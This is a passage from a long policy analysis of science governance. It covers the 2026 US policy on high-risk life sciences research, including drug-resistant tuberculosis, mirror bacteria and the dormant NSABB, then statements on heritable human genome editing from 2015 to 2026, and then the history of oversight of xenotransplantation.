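Under the 2017 policy, the project would almost certainly have stayed with the university's safety committees, since tuberculosis spreads too slowly to meet the definition. The 2024 policy would have kept a similar test for Category 2. It would also have expanded Category 1 to all select agents, but that would not have affected the project because the tuberculosis bacterium is not one of them.

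The 2026 policy explicitly lists drug resistance, and the scientists are trying to produce it, so they can't easily argue that it is merely a possible outcome. Their application depends on whether a resistant strain could do serious harm to society. They could argue that tuberculosis spreads slowly and that other drugs would still work. An official could answer that drug-resistant tuberculosis already kills many people and is expensive to treat. Both arguments are reasonable, and the policy sets no threshold for serious harm.

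Studying resistant bacteria from patients would be easier to justify, because the laboratory would not be creating the resistance. Such studies may answer some of the scientists' questions, but they would not always show which genetic change caused the resistance.

### Arguments for and against the new policy

The government argues in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from HHS's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), that one clear standard will replace several complicated and subjective ones. It says that scientists, universities and agencies will each be accountable for their judgement, and that a public-facing body will examine difficult cases. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, a summary for a federation of scientific societies, describes the main change as a shift in focus from a limited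 list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research.

There is a good argument for that change, because a list can't include a pathogen that nobody has made yet, and the 2014 pause had already shown that a list can poorly match the research it is meant to cover. But a list is easy to apply, whereas under the new approach two universities could reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment.

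Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had criticised P3CO as too weak and is now at Stanford, said in the Huxiu article that the policy could prove too permissive or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Her claim about motive is difficult to prove, and ASPR denies any intention to impede basic or applied research. Her worry about the effect is better supported, because the 2025 suspensions had already stopped tuberculosis and antibody projects that could have continued under earlier policies.

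The evidence on benefits is mixed. GAO found general agreement that gain-of-function research had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread. Its eight experts split evenly on whether the research had also helped to produce vaccines and treatments, and seven of them accepted that it can pose safety and security risks. These findings support strict review of the most dangerous experiments, but they give little help in deciding whether a drug-resistance study is one of them.

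### The October and November deadlines

The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to establish the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to universities. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published the body's charter or its members' names, and NIH does not appear to have published its guidance. The body and the guidance could exist without a public announcement, though the body is supposed to be public-facing.

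In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still listed the guidance as something to watch for. The newest item is from 16 November, so the page may not have been updated to include a notice issued on or after the deadline. It does show that on 13 November NIH published guidance for a policy on screening synthetic DNA orders, which the same executive order had called for. Researchers with federal money will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the screening rules, which gives private suppliers a commercial reason to comply.

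The delay matters because the 2025 suspensions have no expiry date. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH told researchers in July that their projects would remain paused until both the guidance and the review body were in place. The government can therefore keep a project paused by failing to create the body that might clear it. The tuberculosis researchers have so far waited about a year and a half, and American IVF researchers were held up in a similar way for thirteen years after 1980.

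### Mirror bacteria

The 2026 policy also covers mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many molecules in living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror version. The viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The scientists thought building one was probably at least a decade away, and called for researchers not to try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. One of them, Kate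 Adamala of the University of Minnesota, stopped her own work towards a mirror cell.

Like the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, the mirror-life warning came from researchers worried about their own field before any accident. But Berg and his colleagues asked for a pause in experiments that laboratories could already do, and expected to resume most of them within months. The mirror-life group wanted scientists to give up a distant goal, perhaps permanently, which is easier to accept while no laboratory is close to reaching it.

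About nineteen months later, the government included the "creation of mirror organisms" in its ban through a footnote to the first of the seven outcomes. The intention is clear, though the footnote does not fit there very well, because that outcome concerns making an existing agent more harmful and a mirror bacterium would be entirely new. According to Huxiu, no government had yet banned the research by law.

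Scientists disagree about whether to ban the creation of mirror bacteria now. Supporters of an early ban argue that it would disrupt little because nobody yet has a career, company or large grant that depends on making them. Those who prefer to wait argue that the danger is theoretical, and that a badly worded rule could deter research on mirror-image molecules, some of which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The American ban mostly avoids this second problem because it covers only organisms. However, the footnote doesn't specify how close to a complete organism a project may come before officials count it as an attempt to create one.

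As with the rest of the policy, a private company or another government could still fund the work.

### The NSABB's dormancy

The NSABB took part in every stage of this dispute, from the bird flu papers to the review of P3CO, but the 2026 policy gives it no role. Congress requires the board by statute, so HHS can't close it on its own, though it has become dormant. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page lists five voting members, while the charter allows 25. It lists no meetings since 21 November 2024, compared with the charter's estimate of about three a year.

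The board was already meeting less often. NIH's page lists 23 meetings in the twelve years to May 2017 and five in the seven and a half years after that. It lists none between May 2017 and January 2020, when HHS was putting P3CO into practice. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out the two-day meeting on the bird flu papers in March 2012.

HHS filed the board's most recent known charter on 7 April 2024, and it was due to expire two years later. It is unclear whether HHS has renewed it. NIH's page still shows the 2024 text and no renewal notice has been found, but agencies do not always update such pages promptly. The board would probably still legally exist under its statute without a renewal, and a renewed charter would not fill its twenty empty seats.

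The board also left a task unfinished. After the 2024 policy came out, the government asked it how to reduce the risks from AI models and other software that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The board was to suggest ways to test how well AI models can help with particular dual-use tasks in biology, and how readily they do so. It was also to consider safeguards for models people use online, identity checks for customers, and rules for releasing risky models and datasets.

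NIH's page still describes this as current work and lists no report from it. The request was tied to the goals of the 2024 policy, which the government has since replaced. The new policy exempts purely computational research from the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A scientist can therefore use federal money to design a pathogen on a computer, and the gain-of-function rules apply only if someone proposes to make it.

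OSTP is instead to convene a group of government agencies to monitor AI in biology. The group could draw on classified information and may act faster than an advisory board with few members. But the NSABB would normally have had to deliberate in public and publish its advice. The new policy gives the group no deadline and does not require it to publish anything.

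## Statements against heritable human genome editing, 2015 to 2026

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the change passes to a child and its descendants. Since 2015, scientific academies, professional societies and groups of researchers have repeatedly advised against using it to make babies for now. The moratorium that biologists called for in 1974 was soon followed by rules and a committee to apply them. Nobody set up such a committee for heritable editing, although a Chinese scientist announced the first edited babies in 2018 and several companies have since raised money to develop the technique.

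### The calls of 2015

CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, made gene editing cheap and fairly easy after 2012. By early 2015 scientists had heard that a Chinese team had used it on human embryos, and two groups of researchers published appeals before the team's results came out.

Lanphier, Urnov and colleagues made the stricter appeal in *Don't edit the human germ line* (*Nature*, 2015). According to Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*, they wanted researchers to agree not to modify human embryos at all, even for laboratory study. They all worked on editing somatic (non-reproductive) cells, where changes are not passed on to a patient's children. They had a commercial as well as an ethical interest, because they feared that a public outcry over embryos would hold back their own treatments.

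The other appeal, in *Science*, came from a group that Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, had gathered in Napa, California. The group included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar. According to a list in *Moral reasons to edit the human genome*, it "strongly discouraged" any attempt to make edited babies but supported open laboratory research. The International Society for Stem Cell Research took much the same position but called it a moratorium. NIH said it would not fund any editing of human embryos.

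That December the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington, chaired by Baltimore. The organising committee's statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called it "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use unless and until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Any use would also need proper regulation. The New York Times' *Scientists Seek Moratorium on Edits to Human Genome That Could Be Inherited* (2015) described this as "in effect" a moratorium, though the committee had not used the word.

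The committee did not explain whose agreement would count as societal consensus or who would decide that it existed. It wanted the question revisited regularly but did not assign anyone to do so. The academies' presidents thanked the committee and welcomed its call for them to keep leading a global discussion, according to the Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015).

### From "not until" to "only if"

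In February 2017 a committee of the US academies published a longer report, *Human Genome Editing*. It concluded that trials should not start until research had clarified the risks and benefits. After that, regulators might allow them for compelling medical reasons where no reasonable alternative existed, with strict oversight and as much openness as possible. As *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* notes, the report called for neither a moratorium nor a ban. It recommended continuing public involvement but no longer made broad societal consensus a condition of going ahead.

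*Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* reports that the German Ethics Council noticed this change from forbidding the practice while its risks were unknown to allowing it once scientists had measured them accurately. Both the 2015 conditions and the 2017 criteria would have ruled out a trial in 2017. But once a method was safe, a regulator could approve a trial under the 2017 criteria on mainly medical and technical grounds, without waiting for society to agree as the 2015 conditions required.

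### He Jiankui

In late November 2018, just before the academies' second summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had produced twin girls from edited embryos. He had used CRISPR to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A third edited baby was born later.

The experiment met neither of the 2015 conditions. It also failed the 2017 criteria, because only the fathers had HIV, and clinics could already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm. The edits did not reproduce the natural CCR5 variant that protects some people from HIV, and there is still no proof that they protected the children. MIT Technology Review reported that losing CCR5 may make some other viral infections more dangerous.

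He Jiankui nevertheless cited the academies' new report in his 2017 application for ethical approval, claiming that it approved embryo editing for serious disease. This was a bad misreading, but no international body existed to correct it. A scientist could decide for himself whether his project met the criteria, as long as his local ethics committee did not object. The Chinese authorities later found that He Jiankui had forged his ethics documents.

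Several American scientists knew something of He Jiankui's plan. Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford University, learned of the pregnancy by email, and two other Stanford researchers had heard about his intentions. Stanford investigated and cleared all three in 2019, finding that they had not taken part and had raised concerns with him. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, told He Jiankui by email that he was risking the child's health, but remained an adviser to his company for months. Rice University opened an inquiry into Michael Deem, He Jiankui's former doctoral supervisor. Deem's lawyers denied that Deem had done human research.

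So the norm was strong enough for colleagues to object privately, but not for any of them to raise a public alarm in time. This was partly because of confidentiality and partly because it was unclear whom they should tell. At the Hong Kong summit, Baltimore called the case "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

His employer and the Chinese state punished him. His university dismissed him in January 2019, and that December a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. He received three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. China had barred fertility clinics from such editing since 2003, but had no specific criminal offence for it. In December 2020 the legislature made it a crime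 to implant an edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases.

In January 2026 He Jiankui told *The New York Times* that the three children were healthy. No independent source has confirmed this (Zimmer, 2026).

### The dispute over the word "moratorium"

The Hong Kong summit's organisers condemned the experiment, which had become public that week, and kept the prohibition it had breached in place for the present. But their closing text, the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), also said that it was time to define a pathway towards clinical trials, which meant planning for the prohibition's end.

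In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium. The signatories included Berg and Emmanuelle Charpentier, Doudna's co-inventor. They wanted governments to allow no gene-edited babies for a fixed period, and suggested five years. A country could then permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries and found broad agreement among its own people. Laboratory research would continue throughout. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the plan relied on voluntary compliance by governments, with a coordinating body that might be part of the WHO. NIH supported the call.

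Neither Baltimore, who had chaired both summits, nor Doudna signed. Doudna told Scientific American that the time for a moratorium had passed and that the world needed binding requirements, with consequences for breaking them. She also worried that a moratorium of indefinite length would discourage open discussion. Getz and Dellaire (2019), in *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, called the point about length a straw man because the signatories had proposed a temporary halt. Getz and Dellaire were right about the first five years, but after that a country that never reached agreement would have had to wait indefinitely.

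Robert Lechler, president of Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences, wanted clinical use to "remain prohibited" but thought the term "moratorium" was "unhelpful". In the academy's *President's reaction*, he argued that any fixed period would be largely arbitrary and stressed that laboratory work had to continue. The US academies and the Royal Society replied in the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019). They shared the signatories' concerns and repeated that clinical use would be irresponsible for now, but they did not endorse the moratorium. They pointed to a new international commission that would write detailed criteria for trials.

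Almost everyone in this argument opposed making edited babies in 2019, but they disagreed about what a moratorium would lead to. Supporters thought it would make governments publicly reject the practice before anyone approved it. Opponents feared that it would be hard to lift or would spread to useful research. Lechler was right that five years was arbitrary, but even an arbitrary date forces somebody to reconsider. The summits set no date and named no one to judge whether their conditions had been met.

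### The commission, the WHO and the third summit

In September 2020, the academies' commission said that no one should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make the intended change in human embryos without making unwanted ones. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious single-gene diseases, and to couples who had little or no other chance of having a genetically related child without the disease.

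Very few people would qualify for heritable editing. IVF clinics can already test embryos and transfer those without the disease, so editing would mainly help couples whose embryos would all inherit it. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2019 analysis of 19 diseases that found fewer than a dozen births a year to such couples in the United States. The commission estimated that up to 200 couples in India might be certain to pass on beta-thalassaemia, and that thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa might be certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

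The commission also recommended a way to report researchers who broke the rules and an international scientific panel to assess whether the technology was ready, but the panel does not appear to exist.

The WHO had set up its own expert committee in December 2018. According to The Transmitter, the committee first proposed a registry of gene-editing studies, which journals and funders would enforce by refusing to publish or pay for unregistered work. The Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* criticized the committee for not taking up the moratorium. The committee's final reports, in July 2021, recommended stronger national regulation, the registry and a confidential way to report suspect research. The WHO can't compel governments to follow these recommendations.

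The third summit met in London in March 2023. Its organisers called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" because nobody had shown that it was safe and effective, and because the public and political debate was still going on.

| Statement | Position on making babies | What should come first |
|---|---|---|
| *Science* article, 2015 | Strongly discouraged | Wider discussion by experts, the public and governments |
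| First summit, 2015 | Irresponsible | Safety and effectiveness; broad societal consensus; regulation |
| US academies, 2017 | Not yet | Research on risks; then only for compelling medical reasons, without reasonable alternatives |
| Second summit, 2018 | Irresponsible at this time | A defined pathway to trials |
| *Nature* call, 2019 | Moratorium, perhaps for five years | Public notice, international consultation and national agreement |
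| Academies' commission, 2020 | Not yet | Reliable editing; then only for serious single-gene disease in a few couples |
| Third summit, 2023 | Unacceptable at this time | Evidence of safety and effectiveness; completed public debate; governance |

### Preparing permission or holding a norm?

Some critics think the summits were never neutral. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015), in *Human Genetic Engineering Demands more than a Moratorium*, objected from the start to scientists setting the terms of the debate, much as Krimsky had objected to Asilomar. Andorno, Baylis and colleagues (2020), in *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, argued that advocates were already steering the discussion towards use. The group, which included Françoise Baylis, a signatory of the *Nature* call, wrote that a "small but vocal group" of scientists and bioethicists endorsed going ahead, although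 more than 50 countries had laws or regulations against it. On this view, a detailed list of criteria assumes that heritable editing should go ahead.

The academies' defence is that they said no every time and explained what evidence could change the answer. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist who helped organise all three summits, told Undark that the technology was "getting there" but was not ready. A scientist who expects a method to become safe one day is being honest by saying so, and a prohibition based on false claims about danger would not last.

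The critics are right about 2017 and 2018, when the academies dropped consensus as a condition and then called for a pathway to trials. The 2020 commission also worked mostly on how a country might proceed, and left each society to decide whether it should. But the statements did not become steadily more permissive. The 2020 criteria were very demanding, and in 2023 the organisers made public debate a condition again, even though editing tools had improved.

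### What the law prohibits

None of these statements was binding. The main binding treaty is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997. Article 13, quoted in Hildt's *Human Germline Interventions* (2016), allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and forbids any that aim to alter the genome of descendants. Andorno and colleagues count 29 countries that have ratified the convention. Britain, China and the United States have not, so they rely on their own laws. No country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

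The American barrier to heritable editing is a rider of about 100 words that Congress has attached to the FDA's spending bill every year for about a decade. Normally a company may begin a drug trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application that involves starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and requires the agency to treat the application as never received. The 30 days never begin, so anyone who went ahead would be running an illegal trial.

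This makes the rider strong in some ways. FDA officials have no discretion, so a company can't persuade them with better data. Like the Dickey-Wicker rider on embryo research, the rider is also hard to remove without a fight over a whole spending bill.

But its opponents can end it without a repeal, by keeping the paragraph out of the next annual bill. A House subcommittee left it out in May 2019, and the full committee put it back a few weeks later. Without the paragraph, the FDA would judge an application on safety and likely benefit, as it does for other treatments, and nobody would have to show that society agreed.

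Ben Hurlbut, who co-wrote the 2015 critique with Jasanoff, credits the rider with having "held a line" while people talk. That is fair, but the rider came from legislators, not from the summits. It cannot stop an American company from working in a country with weaker rules. NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought the Trump administration might loosen the prohibition because it favoured deregulation and supported IVF.

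### Companies and the call for ten years

In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy asked for a ten-year global moratorium. The Alliance had also been behind the 2015 *Nature* appeal, through its then chairman, Edward Lanphier. The Alliance represents more than 400 companies, universities and other bodies, many of which work on somatic treatments that a scandal could damage.

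Their call was more practical than most earlier ones. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) asked for stronger national bans, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to equipment and materials. The Broad Institute, which licenses several editing tools, already had such a limit. Its written licences forbid using the tools for heritable changes, though non-profit and government laboratories don't need a written licence for internal research.

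Within months, companies were openly pursuing the technique:

- Manhattan Genomics, which Cathy Tie co-founded in New York, announced its plans in August 2025. It closed after a dispute between its founders.
- Bootstrap Bio, in California, ran out of money and closed in late 2025. It had considered trials in Honduras.
- Preventive, in San Francisco, raised nearly $30 million. Its investors include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It says it will establish whether editing is safe before selling it.
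- Origin Genomics is Tie's new company, which she launched in March 2026. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*, reports that it is testing its methods on cells in New York.
- Nucleus Genomics sells embryo screening for $9,999 through more than 165 clinics. It pays for academic research on embryo editing and hopes eventually to offer editing to its customers.

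Most of the information about funding and closures comes from a *Financial Times* article that the Chinese news site Ifeng summarised in October 2026. Chase Denecke, Bootstrap Bio's founder, said that few investors understand the technology or how it could make money. The bans make it harder to see how it could make money, because a company can't easily sell a service that most rich countries prohibit.

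The small number of medical cases is another commercial problem. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, argued that embryo testing already deals with nearly all serious genetic disease, so heritable editing is "only for enhancement". Intelligence and similar traits depend on very many genes as well as upbringing, and many geneticists doubt that editing could change them reliably. But if Berry is right about the market, the condition that editing must have a compelling medical reason would leave these companies with almost no customers, so they have a motive to weaken it. Paula Amato, a fertility doctor who advises Preventive, suggests that editing might later have a limited medical use for couples who produce only a few embryos, some of them affected by genetic disease.

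People in the field also give very different timelines. Berry thought a well-funded group working abroad could produce a pregnancy within 12 to 24 months. Amato, also in June 2025, estimated that the technology would be ready for patients in three to five years. The three societies expected the necessary safety research to take much more than a decade.

In November 2025 the societies repeated their call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, which said that heritable editing must remain off limits until there was robust governance, a compelling medical justification and evidence of safety over several generations. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026), co-written by the Alliance's chief executive, Hunt, asked for "at least" ten years and a societal consensus. The call had originally been for a fixed term.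 It now depended on conditions, as earlier statements had, and again there was nobody to decide when they had been met.

### The Columbia embryos

On 1 June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University released the strongest evidence so far that the technical objections might weaken. Standard CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, and early human embryos repair these cuts badly. In Egli's earlier experiments, some embryos lost a large part of a chromosome, or all of it. The new study used base editing, which nicks one strand and changes a single DNA letter.

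In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) edited PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and a pair of genes for fetal haemoglobin. They found the two targeted chromosomes intact in all 117 cells they examined from the edited embryos. Some embryos developed normally for about six days, and the researchers grew stem cells from three of them.

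Two serious problems remained. In seven of the nine embryos where the researchers could compare several cells, the PCSK9 edit differed between cells, a condition called mosaicism. A clinic can remove only a few cells for testing, so it could approve an embryo whose other cells had the wrong sequence. The guide molecule for the haemoglobin genes also caused the editor to change DNA elsewhere in the genome. The team found unintended changes at 11 of the 14 suspected sites it checked, one of them in about 37% of the DNA reads. The PCSK9 guide caused much less unintended editing.

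Jerabek and colleagues called clinical use "premature" and noted that neither edit would meet the academies' latest criteria, which allow only common, naturally occurring variants. *Nature* published the study in September. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) quotes Jerabek saying that the aim was to understand DNA repair, not to develop a way of modifying human embryos. The next stage will be paid for by Nucleus Genomics, a company whose chief clinical officer, Nathan Treff, is one of the study's authors. The Dickey-Wicker rider rules out federal funding.

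Alexis Komor, a chemist at the University of California, San Diego, thought the team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American academics not to edit embryos. If such an agreement existed, it did not come from the summits, which had explicitly supported laboratory research. A team in Oregon had also published embryo-editing work since 2017. Only the 2015 *Nature* appeal had asked scientists not to edit embryos at all. Fyodor Urnov, who co-wrote it and is now at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zimmer that the new study gave "baby improvers" a manual.

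### Who can say that the conditions are met?

Egli said that a scientist can provide data and then "let others take over". Paul Knoepfler, a stem cell biologist, disagreed in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026). He wanted scientists to stay deeply involved in the discussion and called for a temporary moratorium on heritable use, but not on studies like Egli's.

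Neither man could point to a body responsible for taking over. Each summit's organising committee finished its work when it published its statement, and the academies' commission closed after its report. No one can therefore rule that base editing meets part of the safety condition, or that a company's claim to meet it is false. Because each new group starts afresh, the statements can't become rigid as the NIH Guidelines did, but the conditions change without anyone having to explain why.

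Because no standing committee is responsible for these statements, nobody can currently grant international permission for a trial. This has had one protective effect, since a committee might have approved a trial, or a government might have packed it with supporters. But it protects people only where national law already prohibits heritable editing. In a country without a clear law, a company can judge its work against whichever statement suits it best, as He Jiankui did.

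*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued for enforceable international rules with credible oversight in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. Doudna wanted something close to this in 2019, and governments have not agreed to such rules since.

The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new molecular methods for reversing an edit undermine the case for prohibiting heritable editing, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (26 November 2026). Reversal could answer the objection that a mistake would pass down a family forever. It would do less for the first child, who might already have been harmed before anyone found the mistake.

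South Africa has reopened consultation on heritable editing. Its national health research ethics council included a section on the practice in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. The council says that neither the guidelines nor the country's health law authorised heritable editing as a treatment, but lawyers dispute how that law applies. A national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 reached no decision on whether to permit heritable editing.

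## Xenotransplantation: committees that closed before the trials began

Heritable editing has never had a standing committee to judge when its conditions were met. Xenotransplantation, which means transplanting living animal cells, tissues or organs into people, had two committees, one in Britain and one in the United States. Both closed in the mid-2000s, at least fifteen years before surgeons first transplanted an organ from a gene-edited pig into a living patient.

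### The fear of pig viruses

Surgeons became interested in animal organs because too few people donate human ones. In Britain alone, 400 to 500 people a year die waiting for a transplant. In the early 1990s Imutran, a company in Cambridge, England, produced a pig with a human gene that helps protect its organs from the human immune system. *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion* reports that two of ten monkeys given hearts from Imutran's pigs lived for more than 60 days, and that newspapers began to write as though human trials were close.

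The main danger to the public was infection. A transplant carries an animal's microbes directly into a patient taking drugs that weaken the immune system. A pig virus might adapt to humans inside the patient, then spread to the patient's family and beyond. HIV, which came from apes and spread for decades before doctors noticed it, showed how serious such an infection could become.

Raising pigs in clean, closed herds keeps out most microbes, but porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs) are part of every pig's DNA. In 1997 researchers showed that these viruses could infect human cells in a laboratory dish. That October the FDA put a clinical hold, a legally binding stop, on all pig transplant trials until researchers had developed tests for PERV infection.

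### Bach's call for a moratorium

Bach, Fishman and colleagues (1998), in *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation*, went further and called for a moratorium on all human xenotransplantation. Fritz Bach was a transplant surgeon at the Sandoz Center for Immunobiology in Boston, so the call came from inside the field. He made the case that January at a federal policy workshop, which Seachrist covered for the news service BioWorld.

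Bach described xenotransplantation as the inverse of immunisation. A vaccine protects the population at a small risk to the person who receives it, whereas a pig organ may save one patient while putting everyone else at risk. The patient's consent therefore wasn't enough, and Bach and his colleagues wanted a public process to decide whether the work should go ahead at all. They also wanted a national body to regulate it if the moratorium ever ended.

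Daniel Salomon, a researcher at the Scripps Research Institute, told the workshop that he agreed with everything in the paper "except the conclusion", because public discussion was already under way and didn't require a halt. Another problem with Bach's argument is that much ordinary medicine, such as the heavy use of antibiotics, also puts strangers at some risk, and nobody asks the public to consent to each case. The argument works only if the risk from xenotransplantation is unusually large or unusually uncertain, and in 1998 it was clearly uncertain.

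The FDA did not adopt the moratorium. Its advisers had said in December 1997 that some trials could continue while researchers studied animals and the patients already treated, and the FDA lifted its hold one trial at a time. Diacrin, a Massachusetts company, was soon transplanting pig nerve cells into people with Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease and epilepsy. Companies could meet the FDA's technical condition, a test for the virus, but no company could have met Bach's condition by itself.

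Another speaker, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, proposed a national committee like the RAC to review protocols in public, with a public list of trials and a registry to track patients and perhaps their families.

### Britain's interim authority

Britain had already acted in January 1997, when the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, in effect banned pig transplants for the time being and created the UK Xenotransplantation Interim Regulatory Authority (UKXIRA). According to The Pharma Letter's *UK to ban pig transplants to humans says Dorrell*, he was following an expert group's advice to set up a national standing committee.

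Although it was called an authority, UKXIRA only advised ministers on each application. Beyleveld, Finnegan and Pattinson explain in *The Regulation of Hybrids and Chimeras in the UK* that its decisions were not legally binding. The health department's guidance covered only the National Health Service (NHS). A surgeon would still have been unwise to ignore that guidance, because NHS doctors' contracts require them to follow NHS policy and the General Medical Council can end a doctor's career.

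UKXIRA considered severe conditions for patients. Progress Educational Trust's *UK's first xenotransplantation license imminent* describes a draft under which patients would have to promise never to have children, never to give blood and to use barrier contraception for life. The authorities would also register and monitor patients' present and future sexual partners. Volunteers in a medical trial can normally withdraw at any time, but someone who might be carrying a new virus could not be allowed to opt out of surveillance.

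Companies continued to plan trials at first. Imutran, by then owned by the Swiss drug company Novartis, was talking to transplant clinics and hoped to begin trials within a year, according to Progress Educational Trust's *First xenotransplantation trials within a year*. But in February 2001 UKXIRA's annual report warned that it might never be possible to protect the public from animal viruses (reported in Woolf, 2001, *Pig organ transplants 'too risky' for humans*, *The Independent*).

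UKXIRA received four applications between 1998 and 2003. It approved none, mostly because the applicants had not supplied enough information, according to Wright's (2006) review of Sheila McLean and Laura Williamson's book *Xenotransplantation: Law and Ethics*. McLean and Williamson had written a legal review for UKXIRA. The health department chose not to publish it, although it published the companion reviews on infection and physiology. In July 2003, an MP asked why (Hansard 2003). In their book, McLean and Williamson argued that UKXIRA would be badly hampered without a basis in statute.

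The government instead closed UKXIRA on 12 December 2006. The minister's statement, in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2006), explained that nobody had carried out a xenotransplant in Britain and that few, if any, were likely in the next few years. It added that European law on medicines and Britain's 2004 clinical trials regulations now covered xenotransplantation, so UKXIRA had "completed its work".

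The first reason was sound, but the second was only partly true. A company testing pig cells as a medicine would need approval from the medicines regulator, the MHRA, and could be prosecuted for going ahead without it, a much stronger control than UKXIRA had offered. But Beyleveld and his co-authors doubted at the time that a whole organ counted as a medicine. Unlike UKXIRA's policy, the new guidance also allowed experimental treatment outside a research study if a hospital's clinical governance committee agreed.

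### The American committee

The US Secretary's Advisory Committee on Xenotransplantation (SACX) first met in February 2001. Relias Media's *Xenografts* lists animal rights advocates, bioethicists, transplant scientists and infectious disease experts among the committee's 18 members, along with a man who had received pig cells for Parkinson's disease. The committee's charter let it consider "ongoing and proposed protocols" as well as general policy (summarised in Federal Register, 2003). It could only advise the health secretary, and the FDA still decided which trials could start.

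SACX drafted two reports in 2004, one on informed consent and one on the state of the science. An archived HHS page shows that the committee was still inviting comments on both in April 2005. HHS discontinued it that June.

The official notice, in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Xenotransplantation Action Plan*, gives no reason for closing SACX. The department didn't have to give one, since it could let the committee's charter lapse. The notice calls xenotransplantation "an important public health issue" and mentions "a number of options" for dealing with it in future, but doesn't list them. A lack of trials may explain the closure, as it partly did in Britain, but SACX was in the middle of its work when it ended.

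### Gene-edited pigs

The field revived because companies could use CRISPR to change many pig genes at once. They could remove the sugars that provoke immediate rejection and add human genes that dampen the immune response and prevent clotting.

In January 2022 surgeons at the University of Maryland gave a gene-edited pig heart to David Bennett, who was dying of heart failure and lived for another two months. In March 2024 surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital transplanted a kidney from a pig bred by the American company eGenesis. The FDA allowed both operations under its expanded access (or "compassionate use") rules, which let a seriously ill patient receive an unapproved treatment outside a trial.

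By September 2026 five patients had received an eGenesis kidney in this way, and three of the kidneys had worked for more than eight months. One patient, Tim Andrews, went without dialysis for 271 days, according to *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive* (Kuta, 2026). Doctors then removed the pig kidney, and he received a human one 82 days later.

The FDA cleared the first formal trial of pig kidneys in early 2025. It has also cleared several other trials of pig organs, including one in which a pig liver outside the body supports patients with liver failure. These are three of the transplant trials:

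| Trial and company | Organ | Planned patients | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPAND, United Therapeutics | Kidney | 50 | First transplant announced November 2025; recruiting |
| RESTORE, eGenesis | Kidney | 33 | Expected to start in early 2027 |
| EXPRESS, United Therapeutics | Heart | Up to 2 at first | Cleared in May 2026 |

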